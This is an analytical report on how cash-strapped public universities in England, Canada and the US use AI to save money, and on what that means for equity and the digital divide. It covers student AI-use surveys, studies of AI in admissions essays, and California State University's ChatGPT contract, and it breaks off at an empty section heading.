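# Equity and the digital divide when public universities use AI to cut costs

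## How AI saves universities money and how that can widen gaps

Public universities increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that their staff used to do, or that nobody had time to do. Software answers questions about enrolment and fees, estimates which students are likely to leave, monitors exams through laptop cameras, drafts teaching material and compares courses taken elsewhere with the university's own. McLean (2026), in *How to navigate AI adoption*, adds course scheduling and reminder messages, and describes protests by American students and staff in 2026 against AI on their campuses. Many of these uses are efficiency measures, meant to deliver the same service with less staff time or money. Whether they are fair depends on how they affect the gap between students who have money, good internet connections and free time and students who lack them.

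### Why the money is short

A fall in foreign student numbers has caused much of the financial damage to universities in England and Canada. English universities earn far more from a foreign student than from a British one. The Office for Students' *Financial sustainability of higher education providers in England 2026* (2026), the regulator's yearly analysis of 279 public and private institutions, reports that in 2024-25 they earned £11.7 billion in fees from 1.34 million British undergraduates and £5.3 billion from 244,000 foreign ones. That works out at about £8,700 and £21,700 per student. That year, 35.8 per cent of the institutions ran a deficit. On 3 December 2026 the regulator warned that income for 2026-27 would fall £1.4 billion short of the sector's earlier forecasts because too few foreign students had come, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *English universities struggle with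 foreign student dropoff*.

Canada's federal government capped study permits in 2024. *Feasibility study*, a Statistics Canada paper (Blain, Lebel and colleagues, 2026), estimates that public colleges and universities lost about 124,000 international students, or 29 per cent, over the next two academic years, and that college programmes lost 42 per cent. Many institutions had recruited abroad because the provinces were investing less. Ontario is the extreme case. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, calculates that seven other provinces spend more than twice as much per student.

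Funding pressure is milder in the United States. Public funding per student fell by 1.0 per cent after inflation in fiscal 2025, to $12,082, according to *Despite record $130.7 billion in public higher education appropriations*, a release from SHEEO, the association of state higher education officials. This was the first fall since 2012, and it happened because enrolment grew faster than total funding, which reached a record. Funding per student was still 16.4 per cent above its 2019 level, but total revenue per student, including tuition, fell for the third year running.

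### Four ways AI can save or bring in money

The most obvious way for a university to save money with AI is to replace staff time. Staff answer the same question about a fee deadline several hundred times, and a chatbot can answer it at almost no cost per reply. The payroll shrinks only if the university then employs fewer people, usually by leaving a post empty when someone leaves. If everyone stays, the university has bought extra capacity, which may be useful but does not help close a deficit.

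A university can also keep its staff and assign each of them more students. Suppose an adviser costs $60,000 a year and advises 300 students, or $200 per student. If software drafts routine emails and the same adviser takes on 500 students, the cost falls to $120 per student. If the adviser works 1,600 hours a year, the time available per student falls from 5 hours 20 minutes to 3 hours 12 minutes. Most students may never notice, because the software now does the part of the work they needed. But a student with a complicated problem, such as a lapsed loan and a sick child, still needs the time with an adviser that has been cut.

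A site licence is one contract that gives everyone at an institution access to a product, at a lower price per head than separate subscriptions. Who saves depends on who was paying before. Suppose a university with 20,000 students buys a site licence for $400,000, and half the students would otherwise have paid $100 a year each for the tool. Those students save $1 million a year between them, and the other 10,000 gain access. The university is $400,000 worse off unless it cancels something else. A site licence can therefore benefit students while adding to the strain on the university's budget. California State University faced this tension when it bought ChatGPT for its whole system in a year of threatened state cuts.

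Finally, AI can raise income by helping universities keep students who would otherwise leave. According to SHEEO, American public institutions collect an average of $7,459 a year in net tuition per full-time student, so a university that persuades 100 students to stay one more year takes in about $746,000. At the average fee income given above, an English university earns roughly £17,500 by keeping a British undergraduate for a second and third year, and about £43,000 by keeping a foreign one. This is the only way of using AI to improve a university's finances that also clearly serves struggling students, although it gives universities more reason to keep the students who pay most.

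These savings are not automatic. *Is There an AI Digital Divide in Higher Ed?* (Drozdowski, 2025) summarises a survey of college staff about AI by Educause, a non-profit association for information technology in higher education. A quarter of respondents at large institutions said that AI tools increase workloads. When asked how their institution was paying for its AI projects, 41 per cent did not know. The survey is more than a year and a half old and the tools have improved a great deal since, but better models do not fix accounting problems such as staff not knowing how projects are funded.

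### The digital divide, and the students most exposed to it

The digital divide is a set of inequalities, and researchers usually sort them into three levels:

- The first level is unequal access to devices, internet and software. A student who writes essays on a phone with a small data allowance is on the wrong side of it.
- The second level is unequal skills and uses. Of two students with the same chatbot, one may ask it to find the weak step in an argument while the other asks for a finished essay.
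- The third level is unequal benefits. Two students may use the tool equally well, and one turns the result into a better job because a relative knows an employer.

A site licence removes one barrier at the first level, the price of the software, but it doesn't help a student whose laptop is broken. It may leave the other two levels unchanged or make them matter more, because once everyone has the tool, who benefits depends on how well they can use it.

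There is also a divide between institutions. In the Educause survey, a third of institutions with more than 10,000 students built their own AI applications, compared with 18 per cent of those with fewer than 5,000. If better-equipped universities with better-off students get more out of AI, the gap between richer and poorer students can grow across a country even as it narrows within each university.

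Non-traditional learners are students who are older, part-time, working, raising children, returning to study or studying at a distance. A nurse on day shifts can rarely use an office that opens from nine to five, so help at midnight could be worth more to this group than to any other. These students are also easy to miss in the figures. Blain and colleagues leave part-time students out of their Canadian estimates. American funding figures count full-time equivalents, so two half-time students appear as one, though each needs a login, an enrolment record and someone to answer questions. Wonkhe's *OfS sees risks to sector financial stability* (2026) points out that England's early count of the autumn intake omits many people who apply directly to a local university and start at unusual times of the year. An evaluation built on counts like these may find that an AI service works well without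 showing whether it works for non-traditional learners.

Portability means whether students can take their credits and tools with them when they move or graduate. Credits are portable if a new university accepts them towards its degree. If it refuses them, the student pays for the same material twice and finishes later. Tools are portable if the student keeps the account, with its saved work and history, after leaving the institution that paid for it. Under a site licence, access normally ends with enrolment. This can matter a good deal to someone who stops for a year to earn money, or who moves from a two-year college to a university halfway through a degree, though it hardly matters to someone who arrives at 18 and graduates at 22.

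### How everyone can gain while the gap grows

Suppose that 60 per cent of better-off students and 45 per cent of poorer students at a university complete their degrees. The gap is 15 percentage points (60 minus 45). These rates and the gains that follow are invented.

One AI measure raises completion from 60 to 62 per cent among better-off students and from 45 to 51 per cent among poorer ones, which shrinks the gap from 15 points to 11. Another raises completion from the same starting rates to 66 and 47 per cent, which widens the gap to 19 points. Both measures help both groups, and if the groups are the same size, each raises the university's overall rate by 4 points. A press release giving only the overall figure would therefore not show whether the gap had shrunk or widened.

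When the groups differ in size, the measure that widens the gap can raise overall completion more than the one that narrows it. If four students in five are better off, the measure that narrows the gap raises overall completion by 2.8 points, and the one that widens it does so by 5.2. A university whose fee income depends on raising its completion rate quickly would be tempted to choose the second.

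There is a serious case that a wider gap isn't bad if poorer students are better off than before, or at least that it is no reason to refuse the measure, since cancelling it would take away the 2 points they gained and help none of them. The reply is that a degree is partly an advantage over other job applicants. If employers start to expect degrees because many more better-off people hold them, the poorer students who still leave without one are worse placed in the job market than before. Universities also seldom have to choose between one measure and nothing. The same budget might have paid for the version that gives 6 points to the students who need them, for example by adding training sessions or lending laptops.

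New services can widen gaps because students with good equipment and confidence tend to take them up first, but they can also narrow gaps because students who already have plenty of help have less to gain. Theory alone does not settle which effect is larger, so an evaluation has to report results for each group separately. It also has to measure something that matters to students. In October 2026, Buti Manamela, South Africa's higher education minister, told university leaders that enrolment alone cannot be the measure of success and that universities should ask whether students learn and complete their studies (SAnews, *Universities urged to balance financial sustainability with public purpose*, 2026).

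### Compared with what?

The same AI software can narrow a gap in one setting and open one in another, depending on whether it replaces a person, a long queue or no service at all. The invented figures below illustrate this with the share of students who fix a problem with a financial aid form before the deadline. Without good support, better-off students are more likely than poorer students to fix the problem, because more of them have a parent who has dealt with such forms.

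| Help available | Better-off students | Poorer students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adviser, seen promptly | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| An adviser, after a long queue | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Nothing | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| A chatbot | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

Introducing the chatbot at a university that had no service cuts the gap from 30 points to 10, and everyone gains. If the same chatbot replaces advisers who respond promptly, everyone loses and a gap of 10 points opens where there was none. The chatbot also does better than a long queue for advisers. The statement that it "helps 70 per cent of poorer students" would be true in all three cases.

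The comparison can also change after a service has started. A university may add a chatbot to a fully staffed office, test it in a randomised trial (a study that assigns people by chance to the service or to a comparison group) and find a real benefit. The trial measured the effect of the chatbot alongside a full staff. If the university later leaves two advisers' posts empty because the chatbot is working so well, its students will be using a chatbot with fewer staff, which the trial did not test.

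Financial trouble makes it harder to choose what to compare a chatbot with. In 2024-25, nearly a quarter of English institutions had restructuring costs, such as voluntary redundancy payments, totalling £218.2 million, according to the Office for Students' *OfS warns against persistent over-optimism*. If advisers were leaving anyway, it would be unfair to compare a chatbot with last year's fully staffed office. But managers who want to cut an office have a reason to claim that students would otherwise get no help, and outsiders can rarely check that claim.

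### Two opposing expectations

On the optimistic view, AI can provide cheap help to students who never had any. Better-off students have long had private tutors, parents with degrees and the confidence to approach professors. An extra chatbot conversation costs a university very little, so it can offer help to every student at any hour, including first-generation students (those whose parents did not complete a degree) who would be embarrassed to ask a person. On this view, a shortage of money is a reason to use AI, because a poor university could otherwise afford only a service with long waits.

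AI could widen gaps if the universities under most financial pressure are the first to replace staff with software. Poorer students would then get software in place of staff, while richer students would have both. American two-year colleges, which enrol many low-income and part-time students, lost 1.8 per cent of their public funding per student in fiscal 2025, against 0.6 per cent at four-year institutions. In England, Wonkhe reports that the large research-intensive universities recruited more home undergraduates than they had forecast in autumn 2026, while every other group of universities fell short. The English evidence is mixed, though, because the large research-intensive universities also had the sharpest rise in restructuring costs in 2024-25.

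People on both sides can accept that a chatbot is better than a queue and that a good adviser with time to spare is valuable. They disagree about what universities will do with the staff hours that software frees. *A Faster Broken System Is Still Broken* (2026), an opinion article in The EDU Ledger, argues that AI can transform higher education only where institutions use it to redesign student support. An adviser who no longer answers questions about deadlines could use that time to phone students who have stopped attending. But a university with a deficit has a strong reason to keep the savings instead, and then outcomes for poorer students depend on how well the software handles problems more complicated than a deadline.

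## What surveys show about which students have and use AI

Generative AI (AI that produces text, images, speech or code on request, such as ChatGPT) can make up for a missing tutor only if the students without tutors use it. Three large surveys since 2024 have covered students' use of AI, and their results differ. At American research universities in spring 2024, low-income students used generative AI less than other students. In the United Kingdom in December 2025, almost every student used some form of AI, but students from working-class homes used several kinds less. At California State University (CSU), a public system of 22 universities, the differences between groups of students in autumn 2025 were very small.

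### What the three surveys found

Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues at Cornell University and the University of Technology Sydney published the largest of these surveys in the journal *Science* in May 2026. It covered more than 95,000 students at 20 research-intensive public universities. About two-thirds used generative AI, and almost 40 per cent used it at least once a month. Low-income students, women and students from underrepresented racial groups used it less.

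Chirikov told Kapoor, who interviewed him for Berkeley's news service, that these disparities matter even more than the cheating the survey also found. He expects the gaps by income and race to widen, because wealthier families can pay for newer models that are more capable and have fewer usage limits. Students had not yet seen those models when they answered the survey, which Chirikov said feels as if it came "from a past life already".

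The British survey is much smaller but more recent. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) covers 1,054 full-time undergraduates. A polling company questioned them in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Ninety-five per cent had used AI in at least one way that academic year, up from 66 per cent in HEPI's 2024 survey, and 94 per cent had used it to prepare assessed work.

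Stephenson and Armstrong also compared students by the occupation of the main earner in their household. Among students from managerial and professional households, 59 per cent used AI to generate text, against 51 per cent of those whose main earner did manual work or had no job. For both writing code and analysing data, the figures were about 20 per cent against 13. These gaps are smaller in percentage points but larger in proportion, since students from working-class homes were about a third less likely to use AI for these tasks. Part of the difference may come from the subjects the two groups study, which the comparison does not take into account.

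Price does not seem to explain the whole gap, since ChatGPT has a free version. Seventeen per cent of students said expensive tools made them less likely to use AI, down from 20 per cent a year earlier, while 42 per cent feared their university would accuse them of cheating.

The share of students who said their institution gave them AI tools rose from 9 per cent in 2024 to 23 per cent in 2025 and 38 per cent in the latest survey. Half thought their institution should provide them. The 38 per cent figure probably overstates how many students have tools bought by their university, because students most often named ChatGPT when asked which tools they had been given, and many did not specify whether they meant a paid version or permission to use the free one. Kortext sponsored the survey, and the questionnaire gives the company's study software as an example of an AI tool.

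HEPI polled only full-time undergraduates, so its results don't cover part-time students. Its closest evidence on non-traditional learners is a comparison by hours of paid work. Among students without a job, 12 per cent had no interest in using AI, a higher share than in any working group. Students with jobs were also more likely to say that they used AI to improve their AI skills (between 23 and 38 per cent, depending on their hours, against 19 per cent of those without a job). Working students on full-time courses were therefore less reluctant to use AI than those without jobs, but part-time students, such as a 40-year-old taking one evening module, may be quite different.

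CSU's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026) covers a broader public system. Of the 80,626 students who answered its survey in autumn 2025, 53 per cent regularly used AI. The rate differed by no more than five percentage points between racial and ethnic groups, and first-generation students had almost the same rate as the rest. CSU's summary gives no figures by family income, and first-generation status is only a rough proxy for it.

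In the same survey, however, only about one student in four accessed AI tools through the university, compared with more than half of teaching staff and 68 per cent of other staff, even though the system had bought ChatGPT for everyone.

### Why the results differ

The American research-university survey and the other two were about eighteen months apart, and students' habits changed a great deal in that time. The nearest thing to a current national figure for the United States comes from the Lumina Foundation and the polling company Gallup, which surveyed nearly 3,800 students on associate (two-year) and bachelor's degrees in autumn 2025 (The EDU Ledger, *Lumina Foundation-Gallup Survey Examines AI Use Among College Students*). In that survey, 57 per cent used AI in their coursework at least weekly (Marken, 2026, *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits*). At one American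 university in spring 2026, 84 per cent used generative AI at least weekly (Henricksen and Gallagher, 2026, *Students still think they write better than GenAI, but not equally*). In Chirikov's survey, fewer than half had used it at least monthly.

When nearly everyone uses a tool, gaps between groups in whether they use it at all have to shrink. If two equally large groups average 95 per cent, their rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points (100 against 90). If they average 66 per cent, the rates can differ by up to 68 points. Chirikov's results partly reflect who started early, and some students who were behind in 2024 have since caught up.

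Differences between men and women have lasted longer. Marken reports that in autumn 2025, 27 per cent of men and 17 per cent of women used AI daily in coursework. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2025) surveyed students at Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont, in winter 2024–25 and found that 89.0 per cent of men and 78.6 per cent of women used AI during the semester.

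The kind of university matters too. Chirikov described the institutions in the *Science* survey as selective, with students competing hard for grades, while CSU says it exists to serve first-generation, Black and Hispanic students. A first-generation student at a CSU campus has many classmates in the same position, who may share what they know about AI, and that could reduce differences within the system. CSU students as a whole could still lag behind those at richer universities. The Gallup figures are somewhat reassuring on this point, since students pursuing associate degrees, many of them at two-year colleges, used AI at about the same rate as those pursuing bachelor's degrees. However, the abstract of *Beyond the Digital Divide*, a conference paper on more than 700 undergraduates at a large American public university, reports significant disparities between social groups in how they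 use and understand generative AI.

CSU's survey was voluntary, and the university warns that the results may not represent all its students. If AI users are more likely to respond, the survey can overstate overall use and understate the gap between better-off and poorer students. As an invented example, suppose that 60 per cent of better-off students and 40 per cent of poorer ones use AI, and that 30 per cent of users but only 10 per cent of non-users answer the survey. The survey would then show 82 per cent of better-off students and 67 per cent of poorer ones using AI, a gap of 15 points instead of 20. Other patterns of non-response could widen the gap. The survey's large sample of 80,626 responses reduces random error but not bias.

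Weighting survey answers corrects only for characteristics the researchers already know. HEPI weighted by gender, type of institution and year of study, among other things. Contractor and Reyes, whose survey had a response rate of 26.8 per cent, weighted by field of study, but some racial groups remained over-represented. Neither method can correct for the absence of students who ignored the invitation because they don't use AI.

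Finally, the surveys mostly measure whether students use AI, not how well they use it. HEPI's 95 per cent covers use for any purpose, including hobbies, and its examples include Google Translate and YouTube's automatic captions. A student who reads captions and a student who uses a chatbot to test the logic of a dissertation both count as users. The first level of the digital divide (access) may have nearly closed by this measure while large gaps remain in the second (skills and ways of using AI).

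In HEPI's survey, a third of students said they had no experience of generative AI at school before university. At CSU, 53 per cent of first-generation students wanted formal AI training, compared with 45 per cent of other students. First-generation students may feel less skilled, or they may be keener to learn. Either way, a university that buys AI software but cuts its training budget would be cutting something many of these students asked for.

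### Phones, laptops and home internet

We can also infer little about students' equipment from whether they use AI. *Prevalence, Devices Used, Reasons for Use, Trust, Barriers, and Challenges* (2025) reports a survey from March to June 2024 that asked 532 students at a state university in Central Luzon, in the Philippines, about the devices they used for generative AI and the barriers they met. Only students who already used AI could take part, so the survey cannot show how many others did not use it because they lacked a device or had a poor connection.

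Students can easily use a phone to ask a chatbot what a word means or when a form is due, but checking a long report against its sources or running code that a chatbot has written is much harder on a small screen. So a university can probably serve phone users quite well if it moves its enquiries to a chatbot, but may not if it moves its teaching material to an AI platform.

Neither HEPI's report nor CSU's summary separates students by home internet connection or compares rural students with urban ones. Twelve per cent of HEPI's respondents said that AI being hard to access made them less likely to use it, but the example in the question was a tool missing from the university's online learning system, not a slow home connection. Regional gaps could therefore be large without affecting the headline figures. They are also hard to measure, because Contractor and Reyes, like many university surveys,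 recruited respondents by email, and students with poor connections are among the least likely to answer an online questionnaire.

### Free and paid tools

Most students do not pay for AI. The figures below come from different years and different questions, so small differences between them mean little.

| Students | Share who pay or have a paid version |
|---|---|
| Harvard undergraduates who use AI, 2024 | 29.7% |
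| Middlebury students who use AI, winter 2024–25 | 11.4% |
| ChatGPT users in a survey across many countries | 11.4% |
| 129 AI users in a small survey published in 2026 | 14.7% |

Contractor and Reyes collected the Middlebury figure themselves and cite other sources for the Harvard and multi-country figures. The last row comes from *A Systematic AI Adoption Framework for Higher Education* (2026), in which the 19 students who paid said they did so mainly for better functions and more accurate answers. Most students used free versions even at Harvard and Middlebury, which are private and selective. At the time of the Middlebury survey, a typical subscription cost $20 a month, or $240 a year. Men and Asian students were more likely to pay for one, possibly because they used AI more.

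It is harder to tell whether paid AI tools help students more than free ones. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning* (2026) compared students on AI-related courses who had premium access with those who had only free tools. Premium users were more likely to say that AI helped them complete tasks beyond their expertise and improved the quality of their academic work. The gaps were 0.46 and 0.40 respectively, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every premium user gave a higher answer than every free user. These are students' own opinions of how much they benefited. Students who already find AI useful are also more likely to get a premium account, so the subscription may be a result of the benefit rather than its cause.

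In that survey, the answers of students who paid for AI themselves did not differ significantly from those of students who got it from another source. If premium tools help, a university could probably give students that benefit by buying a site licence.

But students have to know that the tool is there. Middlebury gave all its students free access to Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, and only 10 per cent of them knew. Low take-up also raises the cost per user. A $400,000 contract for 20,000 students costs $20 per student, but $80 per user if only a quarter of them use it. Students who rarely visit campus and skim the university's emails, as many part-time and distance learners do, are the most likely to miss out.

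*AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) describes an online workshop of computing educators where participants in at least four discussion groups raised unequal access to paid AI tools. They worried that students without a subscription are at a disadvantage wherever a better tool produces a better result. Some also sympathized with students who refuse to use AI on ethical, environmental or privacy grounds. Another concern was grading. Many teachers now ask for drafts, notes and other evidence of how a student worked, and a better tool can make that evidence more convincing, so the grade partly measures what the student could afford. The workshop did not measure how often these problems occur.

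### Who gains and who loses from AI in admissions essays

One large study of AI use and family income, *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), used application records and essays instead of students' own reports. The team, from Cornell and Carnegie Mellon universities, analysed 81,663 applications to a highly selective American engineering school between 2020 and 2024. They identified poorer applicants by fee waivers, which excuse people with documented financial need from the application fee. To estimate how much of each essay came from AI, they compared its wording with essays from before ChatGPT and with essays they had a chatbot write.

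In the 2023–24 cycle, the estimated AI share was 10 per cent in the essays of applicants with fee waivers and 8 per cent in those of other applicants. About 40 per cent of both groups showed no detectable use. The groups differed in the proportion of heaviest users, which was 22.7 per cent among applicants with fee waivers and 18.7 per cent among the rest.

This appears to contradict the *Science* survey, which found that low-income students used AI less at almost exactly the same time, but both findings can be true. The survey asked students already at university about AI in general, while the essay study covered one task for which better-off families have long hired coaches. A poor student has more reason to ask a chatbot for help with an application essay than with chemistry homework, which they can take to office hours. Survey respondents may also under-report their AI use, and a detector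 can mistake a person's plain style for a machine's.

Applicants with fee waivers used AI more heavily but did not gain from it. Before ChatGPT, 12.9 per cent of them were admitted or waitlisted, against 23.6 per cent of other applicants. In 2023–24 the figures were 12.3 and 26.3 per cent, so the gap grew from 10.7 to 14.0 percentage points. In both groups, more AI-like text was associated with a lower chance of success, even after Lee and colleagues controlled for grades, test scores and other characteristics. The link was stronger for poorer applicants. An essay at the threshold for heavy use was associated with about 22 per cent lower odds of success for applicants with fee waivers and 11 per cent lower odds for others.

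The odds slightly overstate the contrast. Calculated from each group's average success rate, both reductions are a little over 2 percentage points. But poorer applicants had a lower success rate to begin with, so they lost about a fifth of their chances, while the others lost about a twelfth.

The study cannot show that AI caused the loss. The Supreme Court restricted race-conscious admissions in June 2023, shortly before the applications studied, and the pandemic had disrupted poorer students' schooling more than others'. The two groups' success rates had also begun to diverge in 2022, before ChatGPT. Lee and colleagues suggest that poorer applicants may give the chatbot simpler instructions and get text that is easier to recognise as AI-written, or that admissions staff may distrust polished writing from applicants with modest school records. Poorer applicants might also have used weaker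 free tools, but the study could not test this because wording does not reveal which product someone used or whether they paid.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) examined 7,462 applications to a large American public policy master's programme that banned AI. Their findings support the idea that readers mark down writing that seems to come from AI. An AI detector (software that estimates whether AI wrote a text) flagged at least one essay from 69.3 per cent of international applicants in 2025, compared with 38.6 per cent of domestic ones. Essay quality improved after ChatGPT appeared, mainly in grammar, style and clarity, and international applicants' essays improved most.

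Yet applicants who used AI were less likely to get in than similar applicants who did not. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a drop of about 1.5 percentage points in the chance of admission, or roughly 3.5 points for the typical AI user. The programme had no system for detecting AI. In an experiment, staff could often, though far from always, tell AI writing from human writing, and they gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written. Students who used AI to overcome a language barrier therefore submitted essays in better English, but may have reduced their chance of admission.

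### Writing, grades and learning

After students arrive, AI seems to have helped most with the same language barrier. In *Whose ChatGPT?*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected 1.14 million forum posts that 16,791 undergraduates wrote for graded assignments at an American public university between autumn 2021 and early 2024. They scored each post with formulas for readability, vocabulary range and sentence complexity, which roughly measure fluency but do not measure the quality of an argument.

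Scores barely changed in the first six months of 2023. Between October 2023 and March 2024 they were 0.086 to 0.162 standard deviations higher than before ChatGPT (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). Students with weaker English backgrounds (international students, students who spoke another language at home and students who had entered with lower writing scores) improved by an average of 0.088 standard deviations more than their peers. Before ChatGPT they had trailed by 0.043 to 0.209 standard deviations, so on some measures the gap closed or reversed.

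Among these students, those from higher-income families gained more than those from low-income families, by 0.025 standard deviations on average, and those whose parents had attended college had an advantage of 0.015. These differences are tiny. An improvement of 0.025 standard deviations would move a student in the middle of a class of 100 up about one place, while 0.088 would move the student up three or four. In some comparisons, the poorer or first-generation students improved slightly more. The difference by family income persisted when Yu and colleagues added data from 2019 onwards, and it was larger in longer posts, so it may well be real. But the narrowing of the language gap is much stronger evidence that the divide is closing than the income difference is that it is widening.

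Yu and colleagues did not observe who used AI. Yu said in an article KQED published that the availability of AI was the most likely reason for such large changes in students' writing. That is a fair inference for the overall rise, but it does not show that richer students used AI more or better. The team left out posts by students who did not complete the course and kept only students who had posted both before and after ChatGPT arrived, so students who dropped out or took a long break from study are largely missing. The team saw no significant change in grades, perhaps because forum posts count for little in most courses.

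Better grades would not show that students had learned more, because AI can raise the mark for a piece of work without teaching the student anything. Chirikov told Kapoor that AI use on assignments may inflate the grades of a whole course compared with what its students know. Randomised trials can separate learning from AI's effect on marks by testing people again without AI. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with people who had more and less formal education. AI narrowed the gap in how well the two groups did a task, but the gap was still there when participants then worked without AI.

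The study's participants were not a class of university students, but the result suggests that a university could draw the wrong conclusion if it judges its use of AI by coursework that students write with AI. The gap between groups would appear to shrink, while a supervised exam in the same subject might show no change.

The way students use AI also affects how much they remember. Contractor and Reyes report that access to AI raised students' test scores in an experiment at Middlebury. A week later, the gains had lasted for students who used AI as a collaborator, for example to explain an idea, but had faded for those who let it do the work. Other experiments that steered learners towards collaborative use improved their later unaided test scores in some cases but not others.

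At Middlebury, 68.5 per cent of students whose first-year grades were below the median used AI at least a few times a month, against 54.1 per cent of those above it. AI could help struggling students catch up if they mostly ask it for explanations, but if they mostly have it do the work, they may fall further behind while their assignments look better. Middlebury students do both. Among those in the survey who use AI, 85.1 per cent have it explain concepts and 79.1 per cent have it summarise texts.

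In the HEPI report, Stephenson and Armstrong describe a study in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients alone, with feedback from lecturers, with an AI tool, or with both. Students who had both did best. Those who had only the AI did worst and were the most confident of their answers. The report gives neither the number of students nor their backgrounds, so it doesn't show whether having only the AI hurt poorer students more. A university short of money would be tempted by the AI-only arrangement, in which students have the software but no feedback from lecturers.

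## Buying ChatGPT for a whole university system: California State University

In 2025 California State University (CSU) bought ChatGPT for all its students and staff while it was raising tuition and offering fewer courses. The purchase did not replace any employees or take over any of their work. It added to CSU's spending, and the university's leaders justified it on grounds of equity and jobs. Ed Clark, CSU's chief information officer, told NPR that AI should supplement learning, not replace it, according to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI*.

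Equal access to AI should matter especially at CSU, where about half of the 470,000 students are Hispanic and many have jobs. Michigan Public reports that over a quarter of CSU undergraduates are the first in their families to go to college. Clark puts the share of first-generation students at close to half, probably because he also counts those whose parents started a degree but did not finish.

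### From a no-bid contract to a three-year renewal

In a December 2024 planning document obtained by NPR, CSU's leaders described a possible partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as "a huge branding" opportunity. They signed the contract in January 2025, disclosed it at a trustees' meeting later that month and announced it more widely in February, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI called it the largest deployment of ChatGPT by any single organisation in the world, according to Axios' *Nearly 500K students across California get access to ChatGPT* (2025).

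CSU did not invite competing bids, but its officials said they had compared several companies and found OpenAI the cheapest. Public records support them on price. *Inside Cal State's big $17 million bet on ChatGPT for all*, by the Los Angeles news site LAist, reports that CSU paid far less per student than the other public universities whose contracts LAist obtained. The bill was about $1.9 million for 40,000 users in the first half of 2025, then $15 million for 500,000 users from July 2025 to June 2026.

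CSU had a budget gap of $2.3 billion at the time, even after the tuition increase and the cuts to courses. The state had proposed cutting CSU's 2025–26 funding by $375 million and settled on $144 million, or 3 per cent of the base budget. CSU says the state intends to defer this money to 2026–27 and offered an interest-free loan to cover the delay. CSU withheld pay rises from some staff because their contracts made the rises conditional on new state funding, which did not arrive.

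San Francisco State University, a CSU campus, offered early retirement to most of its faculty over 50 and proposed laying off 50 to 75 tenured and tenure-track professors, according to critics writing for the American Association of University Professors. Tech Policy Press reports that CSU campuses were closing departments and that several had proposed layoffs.

Katie Karroum, a vice president of the Cal State Student Association, told CalMatters that CSU did not consult the association about the contract or warn it in advance. CSU responded that a committee on generative AI, set up in 2024, had already recommended giving everyone access to AI tools and training. The student association had an appointee on that committee, and about three of its two dozen members were faculty.

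In January 2026 faculty members delivered a petition asking CSU to cancel the contract, but CSU renewed it shortly before it ran out in June. According to LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*, the new contract costs $13 million a year for three years, covers up to 675,000 users, and lets CSU cancel each year with notice. Local News Matters notes that CSU was still facing the $144 million cut, and that the state had put off a planned 5 per cent funding increase until 2027.

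On 14 October 2026, members of Students for Quality Education protested outside the administration building at Chico State, as part of demonstrations across the state against the contract (Vasek, *'OpenAI is a scam'*, 2026). Six days later, students at San Diego State called on CSU to cancel the contract, by then a $39 million commitment, and carried signs with a wide range of objections to AI (Hyson, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*, 2026). That month faculty and students also rallied for higher pay and job security after contract talks between CSU and the faculty union stalled (KQED, *Faculty and Students Protest CSU Event, Demand Higher Pay and Job Security*, 2026).

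### What $13 million a year buys

Spread over 675,000 users, $13 million comes to $19.26 each a year, or $1.60 a month. CSU quotes the $1.60 without saying what period it covers, but only a monthly price fits the contract total. The closest rival offered $8 per user per month, or $64.8 million a year for the same number of users, which CSU says the campuses or users would have had to pay.

In 2025 a personal ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $240 a year, about twelve times CSU's price. The University of California, Davis, part of the state's other public university system, is a closer comparison because it buys the same product as CSU, ChatGPT Edu. UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* lists the price for faculty and staff as $144 a year, down from $240.

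| Purchase | Price per person per year |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus, personal subscription, 2025 | $240 |
| UC Davis staff licence after its renewal | $144 |
| Closest rival's offer to CSU | $96 |
| CSU, July 2025 to June 2026 | $30 |
| CSU after the 2026 renewal | $19 |

These prices cover different amounts of use. Under the 2025 contract, CSU users could send only ten messages every five hours to GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models offered, before switching to a smaller model with no limit, according to Cal State Fullerton's *ChatGPT Edu FAQ*. Part of the 2025 discount therefore came from buying less use. Campuses could also pay extra to raise the cap, so richer campuses could still give their students more access than poorer ones, which was the kind of gap the contract was supposed to close. Those models are now out of date, and the renewal may set different limits.

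The price per person also rises if we count only people who use the account. Divided among all of CSU's roughly 533,000 students and employees, the cost is $24 each. In CSU's survey of autumn 2025, 84 per cent of students used ChatGPT, and about a quarter of those used the version CSU provides. If that holds for all students, about 99,000 use CSU's version. Dividing the whole $13 million among them gives $131 each, and including employees who use it would lower the figure. That is still well below $240, though most of these students would probably have used the free version rather than pay that much.

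The licence could save CSU's students and employees, taken together, as much as it costs. Its price equals that of 54,000 personal subscriptions at $240 each. CSU says that tens of thousands of its students and employees were buying their own licences before 2025, so the number of subscriptions it replaces may be close to that. But the savings go to the people who were already paying, and the others benefit only if they use the new account.

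The licence is small relative to the budget. It equals about 0.3 per cent of the state funding from which the $144 million cut came, and cancelling it would have offset only 9 per cent of that cut. The sum is more significant for a single campus. If a professor costs $150,000 a year with benefits (an assumed figure), the 75 posts that San Francisco State proposed to cut cost $11.25 million a year, less than one year of ChatGPT for the whole system. Split evenly among the 22 universities, the licence comes to about $590,000 each, enough for nearly ten advisers at $60,000.

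### The argument for equal access and the reply

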